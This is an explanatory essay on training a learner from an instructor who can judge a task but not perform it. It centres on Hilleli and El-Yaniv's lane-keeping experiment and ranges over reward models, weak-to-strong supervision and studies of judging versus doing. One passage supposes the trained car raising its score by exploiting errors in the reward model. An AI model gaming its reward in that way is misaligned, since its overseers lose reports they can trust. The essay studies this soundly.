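# Learning from an instructor who can judge a task but cannot perform it

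## What does it mean to teach a task one cannot perform?

A person who cannot do a task can sometimes train a machine to do it by judging the machine's attempts. For example, an instructor might be unable to keep a fast car in one lane of a four-lane road, drifting over the line and then overcorrecting out the other side. From the passenger seat, she can still tell at every moment whether the car is in its lane. A computer that learns to steer by trial and error can learn from her judgments, even if nobody ever shows it how to stay in a lane.

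In *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018), computer scientists at the Technion in Israel, tried this on a car-racing game. They wrote that an instructor "unable to perform the required task well herself" can still provide "coherent and learnable instantaneous reward signals". Each adjective in the second quotation sets a condition, and explaining these conditions requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

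### The basic concepts, with one car

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its correct answer.

At each step the learner is in some *state*, which for practical purposes means the information it has at that moment. In the racing game, this was two screen images half a second apart, which together show movement. The learner then takes an *action*, which in the game means pressing the left key, the right key or neither. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions based on states. It may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability, such as 80 per cent left, 15 per cent no key and 5 per cent right.

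One way to obtain a policy is *imitation learning*. Someone drives, the computer records each image together with the key she pressed, and a neural network learns to predict the key from the image. Hilleli and El-Yaniv started this way, with two hours of driving. They point out that the network can be only as good as the driving it copies. Small errors also add up and carry the car into places where the driver never went, and the recordings don't show what to do there. A skilled driver doesn't solve this problem, because she rarely strays and so rarely records a recovery.

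With the instructor who cannot keep her lane, imitation would reproduce the drifting. Suppose instead that she gives +1 to any state in which the car is in its lane and −1 to any other. Such a number is an *instantaneous reward*: it belongs to one moment, and it carries no information about how the car got there or which key should come next. (She could also watch two attempts and pick the better one, which is preference-based learning.) The learner's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and the total it tries to raise is the *return*:

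G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. Only the present reward would count if γ were 0, while distant rewards count almost in full when γ is close to 1. Hilleli and El-Yaniv set it to 0.9.

Three steps are enough to see the sum at work. The car is one lane too far to the left. If the learner steers right at once and reaches the lane by the next step, the rewards are −1, +1 and +1, and the return over the three steps is

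−1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.71.

If it carries straight on for one step and steers only afterwards, the rewards are −1, −1 and +1, which gives

−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09.

The first reward is −1 in both cases, because it depends on where the car is and not on the key that the learner is about to press. The whole difference of 1.8 comes from the later terms. (For the sake of the arithmetic these steps are long enough for a lane change. The game ran at about ten steps a second, so that with γ at 0.9 a reward one second away counted for roughly a third of a present one.)

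The same action can lead to different results on different occasions, so the learner works with the return it can expect on average. The *value of a state* is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The *value of an action* in a state is the expected return if the learner takes that action now and follows the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …], starting in state s with action a.

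With good estimates of Q for the best possible policy, the learner can steer simply by pressing the key with the highest value. In the game, it followed its current estimates on most steps and pressed a key at random on about one step in twenty, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries.

An instructor who drives badly can still teach driving because reward and value are different. A car that is still in the wrong lane but already turning towards the right one has a low reward and a high value. The instructor supplies only the reward, which depends on whether the car is in its lane now. The learner works out the value by trial and error, and with it which key to press and how early, so the instructor doesn't need to know these things.

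The trial and error took about four days of driving and 3.5 million images, far more than any instructor would label. Hilleli and El-Yaniv therefore had the instructor label about an hour of driving, and from these labels a second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the labels for other images. All the rewards during the trial and error came from this model. Hilleli and El-Yaniv compare this to human teaching, where the instructor comments while the student performs, and the student learns the standard behind the comments along with the skill, then later practises alone by that standard.

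The other two adjectives are there because of the reward model. An instructor's judgements are *coherent* if she judges like cases alike. If she calls a car straddling the line good in the morning and bad in the afternoon, no single reward function can fit her labels. Her judgements are *learnable* if a model can predict them in new cases from what the learner observes. Hilleli and El-Yaniv blanked out the speedometer in the images, so if the instructor had judged by its reading, her labels might have been coherent but would still have depended on something hidden from the model.

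### Four abilities inside "can do the task"

When we say someone "can do" a task, we may mean that she has any of four abilities, and she can have some of them without the others.

| Ability | In the lane-keeping case | Does the idea require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the task | Holding the car in the chosen lane for whole laps | No |
| Demonstrating it in part | Getting round the track without crashing, lanes ignored | At a very basic level |
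| Recognising a finished success | Watching a whole lap and saying whether the car kept its lane | Not sufficient by itself |
| Judging progress on the way | Saying at any moment whether things are going well | Yes |

An instructor can recognise a completed task yet have little ability to judge progress towards it. Almost anyone can recognise a solved Rubik's cube, but a person who cannot solve one usually has no idea which of two scrambled cubes is closer to the solution. Someone who can solve it will often break up a finished face to make further progress. An instructor who recognises only the finished cube could reward the learner only when the cube is solved. Reinforcement learning can work with such rewards in principle, but the learner receives no signal until it happens to reach a complete solution. Discounting then makes that signal faint at earlier steps. With a discount factor γ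 of 0.9, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.00003 to the return.

Progress in lane-keeping is easy to judge because the task has no end point. Success means being in the lane at each moment, so a person who can recognise success can very nearly judge progress too. Progress is harder to judge in cooking, where a half-made sauce can look worse than the raw ingredients even when it is developing as it should. Hilleli and El-Yaniv mention cooking and loading a dishwasher among the more complex tasks their scheme might one day handle, but they expect reward models for highly complex tasks to be hard to build.

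Above all, the idea requires the ability to judge progress. Hilleli and El-Yaniv describe it as telling the learner whether its actions "are advancing the task or not". Taken literally, this is more than their instructor did. She labeled states and ignored the changes between them, so a car in the wrong lane still got −1 even if it was moving toward the correct lane, and the learner had to discover for itself that such movement was useful.

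They also ask that the instructor be able to perform the task "only at a very basic level" and demonstrate it at that level, which belongs to the second row of the table. A learner that starts from random key presses crashes a lot, and starting from a crude copy of a human driver makes its practice safer. The demonstration seems more like a convenience than a logical requirement, since a learner without it also improved in the game, though it had about 1.7 times as many accidents early on. The mathematics also doesn't require the same person to demonstrate and judge. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations, depends far more on the demonstrator.

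An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2016), made the bolder claim that the method "enables in principle" an agent that performs tasks "that the instructor cannot perform herself". This is hard to reconcile with the requirement of basic performance, unless "the task" refers to two things. The instructor needs a basic grasp of the broad task, getting a car round a track, but may be unable to do the narrow one, keeping to a single lane.

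The game experiment fits this reading in that the driver ignored the lane marks during the demonstrations, so the learner never saw anyone keep to the chosen lane. But Hilleli and El-Yaniv also call the driver a "human expert", and an automatic speed control held the car at 50 km/h, a speed at which most drivers can keep to a lane well enough. They withheld demonstrations of lane-keeping rather than choosing an instructor who couldn't give them. The two situations look alike to the learner, which has only the instructor's judgments to learn from in either case. They are less alike for the instructor, because being able to drive may help her judge lane position.

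### Three meanings of "weak supervision"

Hilleli and El-Yaniv call what their instructor offers "weak supervision", a phrase with at least two other meanings in machine learning.

Weak supervision most commonly means learning from poor labels. Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* explains that fully correct labels are often too expensive, so researchers want methods that work with poorer ones. Labels may be missing for part of the data, too coarse, or sometimes wrong. A coarse label might state that a photograph contains a boat without marking where the boat is. *Improving fishing ground estimation with weak supervision and meta-learning* applies this approach. Its training data come from catch records, which do not cover every possible fishing ground, and from vessel tracks, which give the grounds' locations inaccurately. The supervision is weak because of these flaws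 in the data, regardless of how well the people who supplied them can fish.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv use "weak" to describe the instructor's own performance of the task. Her labels can still be complete and correct. They carry less information than a demonstration, since "bad" doesn't specify which key would have been better. The full title of the 2016 version refers to both "strong" and "weak" human supervision, where the strong kind is presumably the demonstrations and the weak kind the labels. But in the lane experiment, a label of +1 was reliable and had a precise meaning, that the car was in the second lane from the right. Teaching a task one cannot perform involves this second meaning of "weak", an instructor who performs poorly but judges well.

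The third meaning concerns a supervisor who is less capable than the learner overall. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at the AI company OpenAI asked how people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. No such systems were available to study, so as a stand-in the researchers had a small language model (a program that has learned to predict text) label examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that normally a human or a stronger model supervises a weaker one.

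A supervisor of this kind may fail at judging the task as well as at performing it. Burns and colleagues give the example of a system that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where a human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. They call their problem a special type of weakly supervised learning because the labels are unreliable, which connects the third meaning to the first. They add that the errors are harder to deal with than evenly scattered noise, since the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. Averaging over more labels reduces random errors but does little when the supervisor is wrong about the same sort of case every time.

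The bad driver does not have this problem as long as she can see the lane. She is useful as an instructor because she can judge driving better than she can drive. Burns and colleagues mention a family of methods that also rely on work often being easier to evaluate than to produce. The third meaning applies when a learner becomes so much better than its instructor that she can no longer tell its good work from its bad.

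## What did the steering experiment that stated the idea do and find?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained their driver in four stages. The first three used supervised learning on examples supplied by a human, and the fourth used trial and error with no human involved. They used Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing game with realistic physics. Because they had bought it as a finished program, they treated its internal state as off limits, so the driver had to steer from the screen image alone. It also had to practise in real time, because the game could not be sped up. They estimated that researchers who trained learners on old Atari games with an open simulator could go about 100 times faster. Early mistakes waste more time when practice is slow, which is why so much of the scheme is preparation.

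### Copying a driver who ignored the lanes

The two hours of demonstrations covered three tracks. The driver went as fast as she could while trying to avoid accidents. She ignored the lane marks on Black Cat County, the only track that had them. The recordings contained about 70,000 examples, each pairing an image with the key she was pressing. Hilleli and El-Yaniv used 80 per cent of them for training and kept the rest for checking.

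The imitation network was a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, that gave each of the three actions a probability. Training minimised the average penalty −log P(a|s), where a is the key the driver pressed in state s. The penalty is about 0.22 when the network gives her key a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The trained network, called the *imitation policy*, roughly copied her driving and did not favour any lane.

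### Turning an hour of labels into a reward

The task then changed to staying in one designated lane, and the instructor gave +1 or −1 to about 30,000 new frames, a little under an hour of driving. Training a reward model on such labels is what Hilleli and El-Yaniv call *reward induction*. Their model had the same structure as the imitation network and started from its settings, but it had a single output between −1 and 1. Training minimised the squared error

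(l − R(s))²,

averaged over the labelled frames, where l is the instructor's label and R(s) the model's output for state s.

This loss turns the instructor's two-valued labels into a graded reward, so the learner can receive an intermediate reward in doubtful positions. Suppose the instructor calls a share p of some similar-looking frames good and the others bad. The output that minimises the average loss is then 2p − 1. If she calls 90 per cent of them good, the model should output 0.8, and if she is evenly split, as she might be when the car is astride the line, it should output 0.

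Hilleli and El-Yaniv considered a single model with graded rewards from the instructor, in which dangerous states would get extremely low values. They chose binary labels because the instructor had to judge while the car was moving, and this was easier with two options. In a United States patent on the scheme filed in December 2017, *Method and Device for a Computerized Mechanical Device* (El-Yaniv and Hilleli, 2022), they similarly write that using only two scores may simplify the instructor's interaction with the robot.

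The paper is slightly unclear about who drove during the labelled hour. In most passages the imitation policy drives and the instructor watches, but in one the data are "recorded from a human instructor". If she was only watching, the car drifted in and out of the lane by itself and she just had to notice. If she was driving, she must have kept to the designated lane for part of the hour to produce the good examples, which comes close to demonstrating the task.

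The finished reward model agreed with the instructor on 97 per cent of the frames held back for checking. This is a good result for under an hour of labelling, but the figure is probably somewhat too high. Hilleli and El-Yaniv chose the version of the network that did best on those same frames. Frames a tenth of a second apart also look almost identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training images among the held-back frames. The labelled frames came from Black Cat County, where the learner later practised, so the figure doesn't indicate how well the model would recognise the lane on another road.

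### A second network to prevent crashes

A reward for being in the lane gives the same −1 to a car in the wrong lane and a car against a barrier, so Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained a *safety network* to recognise danger. To produce its training data, a human instructor drove normally, then deliberately drove along the edge of the road or off it, then drove normally again. States with the car on the road and facing the right way counted as +1, and all others as −1.

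During practice, the safety network scored every state. When the score fell below a set threshold, the imitation policy took over steering from the learner until the danger had passed. The imitation policy did not account for the designated lane, but it could usually keep the car on the road, which was enough for an emergency backup. Hilleli and El-Yaniv point out that this choice suited their game but might be a poor one elsewhere. A physical robot might do better to stop and hand over to a person.

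### Four days of practice

For the last stage they used *double deep Q-learning*, in which a neural network estimates the action values Q(s, a). After each step the learner compares its old estimate with a target:

target = r + γ·Q_old(s′, a*).

Here r is the reward from the reward model, s′ is the next state, a* is the key with the highest value in s′ according to the current network, and Q_old is an earlier copy of that network. The method is called "double" because the current network selects the key and the earlier copy estimates its value. If one network did both, it would tend to select keys whose values it had overestimated, and would then be trained on those overestimates.

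Suppose the car is in the wrong lane, so r is −1, and the older copy's estimate for the best key in the next state is 5. With γ at 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If the current estimate is 2, training raises it toward 3.5. The highest possible value is 10, the discounted sum of an endless run of +1 rewards.

The network started with most of its settings copied from the imitation policy. Before practice began, Hilleli and El-Yaniv let the imitation policy drive for a while and trained only the last two layers of the new network, so that it could learn roughly how good the existing driving was before changing it. They then trained the whole network over the four days of practice. The learner pressed a key about 70 milliseconds after seeing an image, because the computer was capturing images, predicting rewards and updating the network during the same drive.

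### Accidents and rewards

To find out what the preparation contributed, Hilleli and El-Yaniv compared three learners. One began with random settings, another from the imitation policy, and the third from the imitation policy with the safety network added. The table gives the average number of accidents per epoch (15,000 frames, or about 25 minutes).

| Learner | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 |
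|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
| Imitation start | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| Imitation start and safety network | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

At first the random learner had an accident about every 13 seconds, compared with every 22 seconds for the learner that started from the imitation policy and every 32 seconds for the one that also had the safety network. But the accident counts show no lasting benefit from imitation alone. By the twelfth epoch, after about five hours of practice, the random learner had caught up, and in the last period it had slightly fewer accidents than the imitation learner.

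The safety network's benefit lasted, and its learner had roughly half as many accidents as the other two in the later periods. However, the emergency driver prevented some of those accidents. It took over less often as training went on, which suggests that the learner itself was also getting into less danger. Hilleli and El-Yaniv add that by the final epochs both learners with an imitation start could complete tracks without accidents. The last column is much higher because it averages over 81 epochs.

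These results don't quite support the abstract's claim that all the components are "essential"; they are better described as helpful, especially early on. The random learner improved a great deal without demonstrations or a safety network. In a separate comparison of two random learners, the one with the safety network earned more reward, so the network helped even without an imitation start.

For keeping to the designated lane, the imitation policy earned an average reward of −0.45, and the trained learner scored higher. If the reward model's outputs were close to +1 or −1, an average of −0.45 means that the car was in the designated lane about 27 per cent of the time. A car that spread its time evenly over four lanes would be there 25 per cent of the time and score −0.5. So the imitation policy did about as well as a driver that ignored lanes, and the learner needed only a modest preference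 for the designated lane to beat it.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv also tested how much the quality of the reward model mattered. They trained a second reward model on only 20 per cent of the labels, about ten minutes of driving, and it reached 66 per cent accuracy. A new learner that practised with this weaker model did worse than the first learner when they scored both with the full model.

That is good evidence that the judgements have to carry over to new images, but it tests only two levels of accuracy. With two possible labels, 66 per cent may not be far above guessing. Labelling every frame bad would be 73 per cent accurate if the car was in the lane for 27 per cent of the frames. The comparison therefore contrasts a good reward model with a very poor one and does not show whether 80 or 90 per cent would have been enough. The scoring also favoured the first learner, which was trained throughout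 to score well on the model that then graded it.

### What the experiment can show about the instructor

Neither the demonstrations nor the safety network favoured the designated lane, so the learner can only have learned about it from the labels. This is the experiment's firmest result, and it supports the central part of the idea.

The evidence about an instructor who *cannot* perform the task is much weaker, because Hilleli and El-Yaniv never measured how well she kept to a lane. The human driving they report suggests some skill, since it included racing round three tracks and deliberately driving along the edge of a road. A direct test would have taken little work. She could have driven some laps in the designated lane, and they could have used the same reward model to score her and the learner.

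The evaluation of the learner has a similar gap. Hilleli and El-Yaniv judged its driving mainly by the reward model that had trained it. If the model mistook some stretch of road for the right lane, the learner could raise its score by driving there. The model's 97 per cent accuracy is only partly reassuring, because it applies to the kind of driving in the labelled hour, and four days of practice may have taken the car into positions that were rare in that hour. The accident counts don't depend on the reward model (the computer registered an accident whenever the speed on the screen dropped sharply), but they don't show which lane the car was in. To check that, the instructor would have had to watch the trained learner and label a fresh hour.

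The driving was also easy. The learner steered at a fixed speed with no other traffic, the car was always the same model, and all the trial and error took place on one track. None of this counts against the idea, since a first demonstration should be simple. But at a steady speed on an empty road, nearly everything the instructor needs to judge is visible at a glance. With traffic, the right lane might depend on what another car is about to do, and the instructor would find it harder to label the present moment.

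### How the claims changed between versions

The experiment first appeared as a preprint, which circulated in slightly different wordings. *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks using Strong and Weak Human Supervision* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2016) reports the same accident counts, the same −0.45 and the same accuracies as the 2018 conference paper, but makes different claims based on them.

| Point | Preprint | Conference paper (2018) |
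|---|---|---|
| The instructor and the lane | She ignored lane marks in the demonstrations | She ignored them and is "unable" to drive in a specific lane |
| Learner against imitation policy | The learner outperformed the demonstration | The same, with a warning that the comparison isn't exactly "apples to apples" |
| Measure of good driving | Average learned reward, assuming the model captures good driving | Mainly the learned reward, with accidents as a second measure |
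| Robots in the real world | The researchers believe the scheme can train them | "A major open question" |

In three of the four rows, the later text is more careful. The warning in the second row is well founded, because the learner had trained for the designated lane and the imitation policy had not. The claim in the first row became stronger, although the experiment was the same and no new measurement of the instructor's driving was added. In the preprint, the general remark about an instructor who cannot perform well appears in the conclusion, as "an additional strength" of the scheme. By 2018 it was in the abstract and in the description of the lane experiment, where it became a statement about this particular instructor.

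The bolder sentence, about tasks that the instructor cannot perform, appears in one wording of the preprint but not in the other or in the conference paper.

### Later work on the same problem

The patent extends the scheme from driving to any task that a robot's sensors can observe. El-Yaniv and Hilleli also describe a way to address one weakness of the experiment. After the learner has improved, the instructor scores its new behaviour, a new reward model learns from those scores, and practice resumes. The labels would then cover the situations that the better driver gets into. The preprint already included this idea, but in the game the instructor gave only one session of about an hour and took no further part. Technion's technology-transfer office still presents the steering task as the proof of concept in *Deep learning of robotic tasks using strong and weak human supervision*.

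*Ignition* (2018), by other researchers, uses the same game but returns to a capable driver. It describes Hilleli and El-Yaniv's system, then replaces the human with the game's own automatic driver, which can read the internal state. The researchers recorded eight hours of racing, which gave over 285,000 labelled images, and trained a network to copy the steering, throttle and brakes. On held-out images, the final network predicted the right steering range 58 per cent of the time and the right pedal action 86 per cent of the time. The researchers expected few problems with noisy demonstrations because the automatic driver always behaves consistently. Since this approach requires a machine that can already do the task, it does not address what a poor driver could teach.

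The *Ignition* project also casts some doubt on how closed the game was, because its makers obtained the car's telemetry through a programming interface that came with the game. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024) used the game's plug-in interface to read the car's state in real time and set its controls. Training from images alone may still have been the right choice for Hilleli and El-Yaniv, who wanted a method for robots without a simulator. But if the same access existed when they ran their experiment, they could have used the car's position to check how long it stayed in its lane, without giving that position to the learner. In the 2024 benchmark, human laps served as a baseline, and learners that trained with them drove faster laps and needed less practice.

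Research on safety during training also came to rely on skilled humans. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), a human expert guarded the learner while it practised, a job that Hilleli and El-Yaniv had given to a network. The learner committed about 30 safety violations in all of its training, roughly a hundredth of the number for ordinary reinforcement learning in the same tests. The set-up was too different to compare this figure directly with the accident counts in Assetto Corsa. It also requires much more of the human, who must drive well enough to rescue the car.

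## Why might a person be able to judge what she cannot do?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv assumed that an instructor can judge driving better than she drives, but they never measured the difference, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. Judging might be easier than doing for at least four reasons, each of which applies only to some tasks.

### Where the gap comes from

The most obvious reason is that doing a task can take physical skill that judging it does not. Keeping a car in its lane takes small, well-timed movements, while noticing that it has crossed the line takes only eyesight and attention. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) mentions basketball coaches who understand the game but could never dunk, and art appraisers who evaluate fine calligraphy without having the steady hand to produce it. Observers lose this advantage when they cannot see the important part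 of the action. For example, someone watching a potter cannot tell how hard his fingers are pressing until the wall of the pot gives way.

Some results are also hard to produce but easy to recognise. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers many years to write but little time to check that it works properly. But a visitor can't tell from every page loading whether the site stores passwords safely, and it could run for years with a security flaw.

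Checking an answer may also take less searching than finding one. Suppose a person has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. She could try dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and she would succeed at the twenty-fourth, 89. If somebody suggests 97 and 89, she needs only one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the same problem with two 1,000-digit primes, where checking an answer takes a split second and finding one is practically impossible.

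However, checking an answer takes less work than finding one only for some questions. Anyone given a delivery route through fifty towns can confirm that it visits every town and add up its length. But to confirm that no shorter route exists, she has to rule out all the others, and knowing one route doesn't help much with that.

Finally, an instructor who judges one moment at a time can leave the planning to the learner, as in lane-keeping, but this fails in chess. Suppose a player captures an undefended pawn, and a beginner watching the game counts the pieces and calls the move progress. The capture has pulled a piece away from the king's defence, and the player loses the game twenty moves later as a result. To label the move correctly at the time, the beginner would have to look as far ahead as a good player. She could instead wait and judge only the final position, but then the learner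 would get a single signal for the whole game.

Two of these reasons apply to the instructor who cannot keep her lane, since she needs neither quick hands nor a plan to judge a student. Her task has little in common with factoring. Evidence for one reason therefore doesn't carry over to tasks that depend on another. The difficulty of factoring large numbers, for example, doesn't show that a poor cook can judge a half-made sauce.

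### The case for a general asymmetry

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI systems with reward models that learn from a user's feedback. They assumed that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", where "easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If this is true, they write, users can train machines to solve tasks that the users could not solve themselves. They offer the assumption as an intuition and don't test it.

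Their argument relies on dividing the work between instructor and learner. After a lost game of Go, somebody has to work out which moves lost it. This is called the *credit assignment problem*. A teacher who corrects individual moves must solve it herself, while an instructor who evaluates only the outcome leaves it to the learner. In the steering experiment, the learner spent four days of practice on work of this kind.

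If people judge better than they perform, a learner could in principle surpass its instructor. An instructor might keep her lane 60 per cent of the time but label 95 per cent of frames correctly. A perfect copy of her driving would also keep its lane 60 per cent of the time. To do better, a learner trained on recordings of her driving would have to detect mistakes that the recordings don't mark. A learner trained on her labels is limited instead by her labelling errors, whose effect depends on which frames she mislabels. This argument assumes that people judge better than they perform, so it isn't evidence that they do.

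Leike and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating an answer is no easier than producing one when a task has very few possible outcomes, such as a yes-or-no question. A person who doesn't know whether a mushroom is poisonous cannot tell whether the answer "yes" is correct. They add that this exception no longer applies if the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This seems right for a mathematical proof, where the reader can follow each step. It is less convincing for the mushroom, since a person who knows little about mushrooms may find a wrong explanation as plausible as a correct one.

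Judging can also require a search for flaws. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about language models, considers a model that writes an entire code base, where a human reviewer would have trouble finding all the subtle bugs. If a second model points out a possible bug, she can much more easily decide whether it is real. The second model's help extends what she can judge, as long as it points to the right lines.

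Wei considers the asymmetry one of the most important ideas in AI, now that reinforcement learning works on a wide range of tasks. His examples, which include Sudoku and crosswords as well as the website, make a good case that such tasks exist, but they don't measure how common or how large the gap is. Applying measurements of language models to people would also require care. A model may mark answers better than it writes them because marking takes less searching. But it has no hands or reaction time, so its results can't be used to study the kind of gap that helps a bad driver. They also wouldn't show whether a person could judge the same answers, because she may know much less than the model about the subject.

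### The case against

One objection to the comparison with factoring is that it starts from a biased sample. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for those problems. But the conjecture only concerns problems already known to be quick to check, so we can't infer from it how many everyday tasks are quick to check. Choosing a good refrigerator isn't in NP at all unless someone first writes down exactly what makes a refrigerator good.

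Producing something is sometimes easier than checking it. Anyone who has learned a little programming can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. Deciding whether somebody else's program will ever stop can be extremely hard, and no procedure can do it for every program. The judge's task is harder because she must assess whatever program she is given, rather than choosing one she understands as the programmer can.

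A good reply to this is that the judge can reject every program she doesn't understand and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, an instructor could label every state she is unsure about as bad. The drawback is that the learner will then avoid good behaviour that the instructor cannot follow. This would matter little for lane-keeping, because a car can easily stay in positions that are clearly inside the lane. But for a task where the best solutions look strange to a beginner, it could rule out most of what makes the learner useful.

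Refusing to give a verdict when unsure doesn't help a judge who has no doubts. A person who cannot program may test whether a program gives the right answers and be satisfied. An experienced programmer would also ask whether other people can read the code and change it later. The person who cannot program isn't unsure about these qualities, because it hasn't occurred to her to look for them.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Leike and colleagues assume that judging a task is easier than performing it. The refrigerator fits that assumption, since judging one can be easier than building one even though few buyers could tell which of two models will break down first. But training depends on whether the judgements are good enough, not on how well the instructor performs the task. In the steering experiment, the less accurate reward model produced the worse learner, and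 the learner would have turned out the same if the instructor had been an even worse driver.

### Tests of knowledge

Kruger and Dunning argue that in many intellectual fields judging and doing depend on the same knowledge. A person who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and not notice when others do. To test this, they gave 84 students at Cornell University a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, the 17 lowest scorers and the 19 highest scorers each looked at five other students' tests and estimated how many answers were right.

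The high scorers' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the low scorers. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the scores, and 0 that there was no such relation.) The low scorers were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test and the high scorers by about 1.8. So the people who did badly were worse judges, although their estimates still contained some information. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because there were only 36 people and the difference was barely statistically significant.

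This result is weaker evidence against the instructor than it may seem, because the grammar test itself tested judgement. Students decided whether an underlined phrase was correct and, if it wasn't, chose one of four replacements, without writing anything themselves. Marking someone else's test required the same judgement, so students who were good at one were very likely to be good at the other. The test was also close to the exception that Leike and colleagues allow, since a choice among five options gives the marker little information.

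In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, each with four cards and a rule. For example, the cards might show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Students had to name the cards they would need to turn over to test the rule (here A and 4, since only those two could break it). Half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to solve such puzzles, while the rest did an unrelated task. When students from the lowest-scoring quarter marked their own ten answers as right or wrong, those with the training marked 9.3 correctly on average, and those without it 3.5. The packet improved their judgement by teaching them how to do the task, so an instructor who judges well but performs badly would be hard to find in this kind of field.

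Kruger and Dunning are better known for a different finding, often called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Across their experiments, people in the lowest quarter did better than only about 12 per cent of the group on average, but they estimated that they had done better than about 62 per cent. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice its absence. Later researchers have mostly criticised this explanation on statistical grounds.

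Part of any test score is luck, so the lowest scorers were, on average, unlucky that day. Their estimates of their own ability will look too high even if they judge themselves sensibly. The limits of the scale have a similar effect. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point out that a student near 0 has much more room to guess too high than too low, and the reverse is true near 100. They asked 665 students in Moscow to predict their exam grades. A model with random errors and limits at both ends reproduced the Dunning–Kruger pattern almost perfectly, without assuming any difference in self-knowledge between weak and strong students.

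In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) measured self-knowledge more directly. They had 151 students and graduates solve visual puzzles with two possible answers and rate their confidence after each one. They measured each person's skill with separate puzzles to remove the effect of bad luck. Poor performers still overestimated their overall results, but their lower scores explained this, not a lack of insight. They were also less confident than good performers. Similarly, *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports that low scorers on a knowledge test were not overconfident.

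The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the marking experiment, because the students in it estimated other people's scores. McIntosh and colleagues also found that poor performers' confidence was a worse guide to which of their answers were right, which confirms part of the original claim. The correlation between solving the puzzles and telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.67. They don't find this surprising, since a person who lacks the information to solve a puzzle also lacks the information to check her own answer. An instructor who watches someone else may be better able to judge, because the other person's attempt can give her information she didn't have, as the suggestion of 97 and 89 does.

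### Players, watchers and novices

Kruger and Dunning expected physical skills to be different, and the coaches and appraisers they mention are plausible examples. But they offer no measurements of either group, and they cite earlier research in which tennis novices were worse than experts at telling whether particular plays had succeeded.

Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008), in *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, showed films of free shots to ten professional basketball players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Each film stopped at one of ten points, between 0.43 and 1.62 seconds after the start, and the ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds. Participants had to say whether the ball would go in or answer "I don't know".

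| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% |
| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% |

The watchers had followed basketball for an average of 17 years, but they were hardly more accurate than people with no experience of the game. When they gave an answer, they were right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the novices and 95 per cent for the players. The difference in wrong answers between watchers and novices could be due to chance. The novices tended to wait until they could see the ball in flight, while the watchers were more willing to guess from the shooter's movements. For training a reward model, the novices' caution might be more useful than the watchers' guesses, because an instructor can leave a doubtful case out of the labels, while the model learns something false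 from a wrong label.

Aglioti and colleagues conclude that practice teaches players to read a shooter's body. The only difference they measured between successful and missed shots in the shooter's body position as the ball left the hand was the angle of the little finger. In a second experiment, they showed people films of shots, stimulated the part of the viewers' brains that controls movement, and recorded the response in a hand muscle. When the film stopped as the ball left the shooter's hand, the players' hand muscles responded more strongly to shots that were going to miss. The other two groups showed no such difference.

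This is an imperfect test of judges who cannot perform. The coaches were former players who had stopped about nine years earlier on average, and Aglioti and colleagues don't report the coaches' results separately from the journalists'. The professionals may also have been unusually good at reading movement before they trained, which could have helped them become professionals. Guessing where a ball will go from half a second of film is a small part of what a coach does, and a coach who is poor at it might still notice over a season that a player's shooting is improving.

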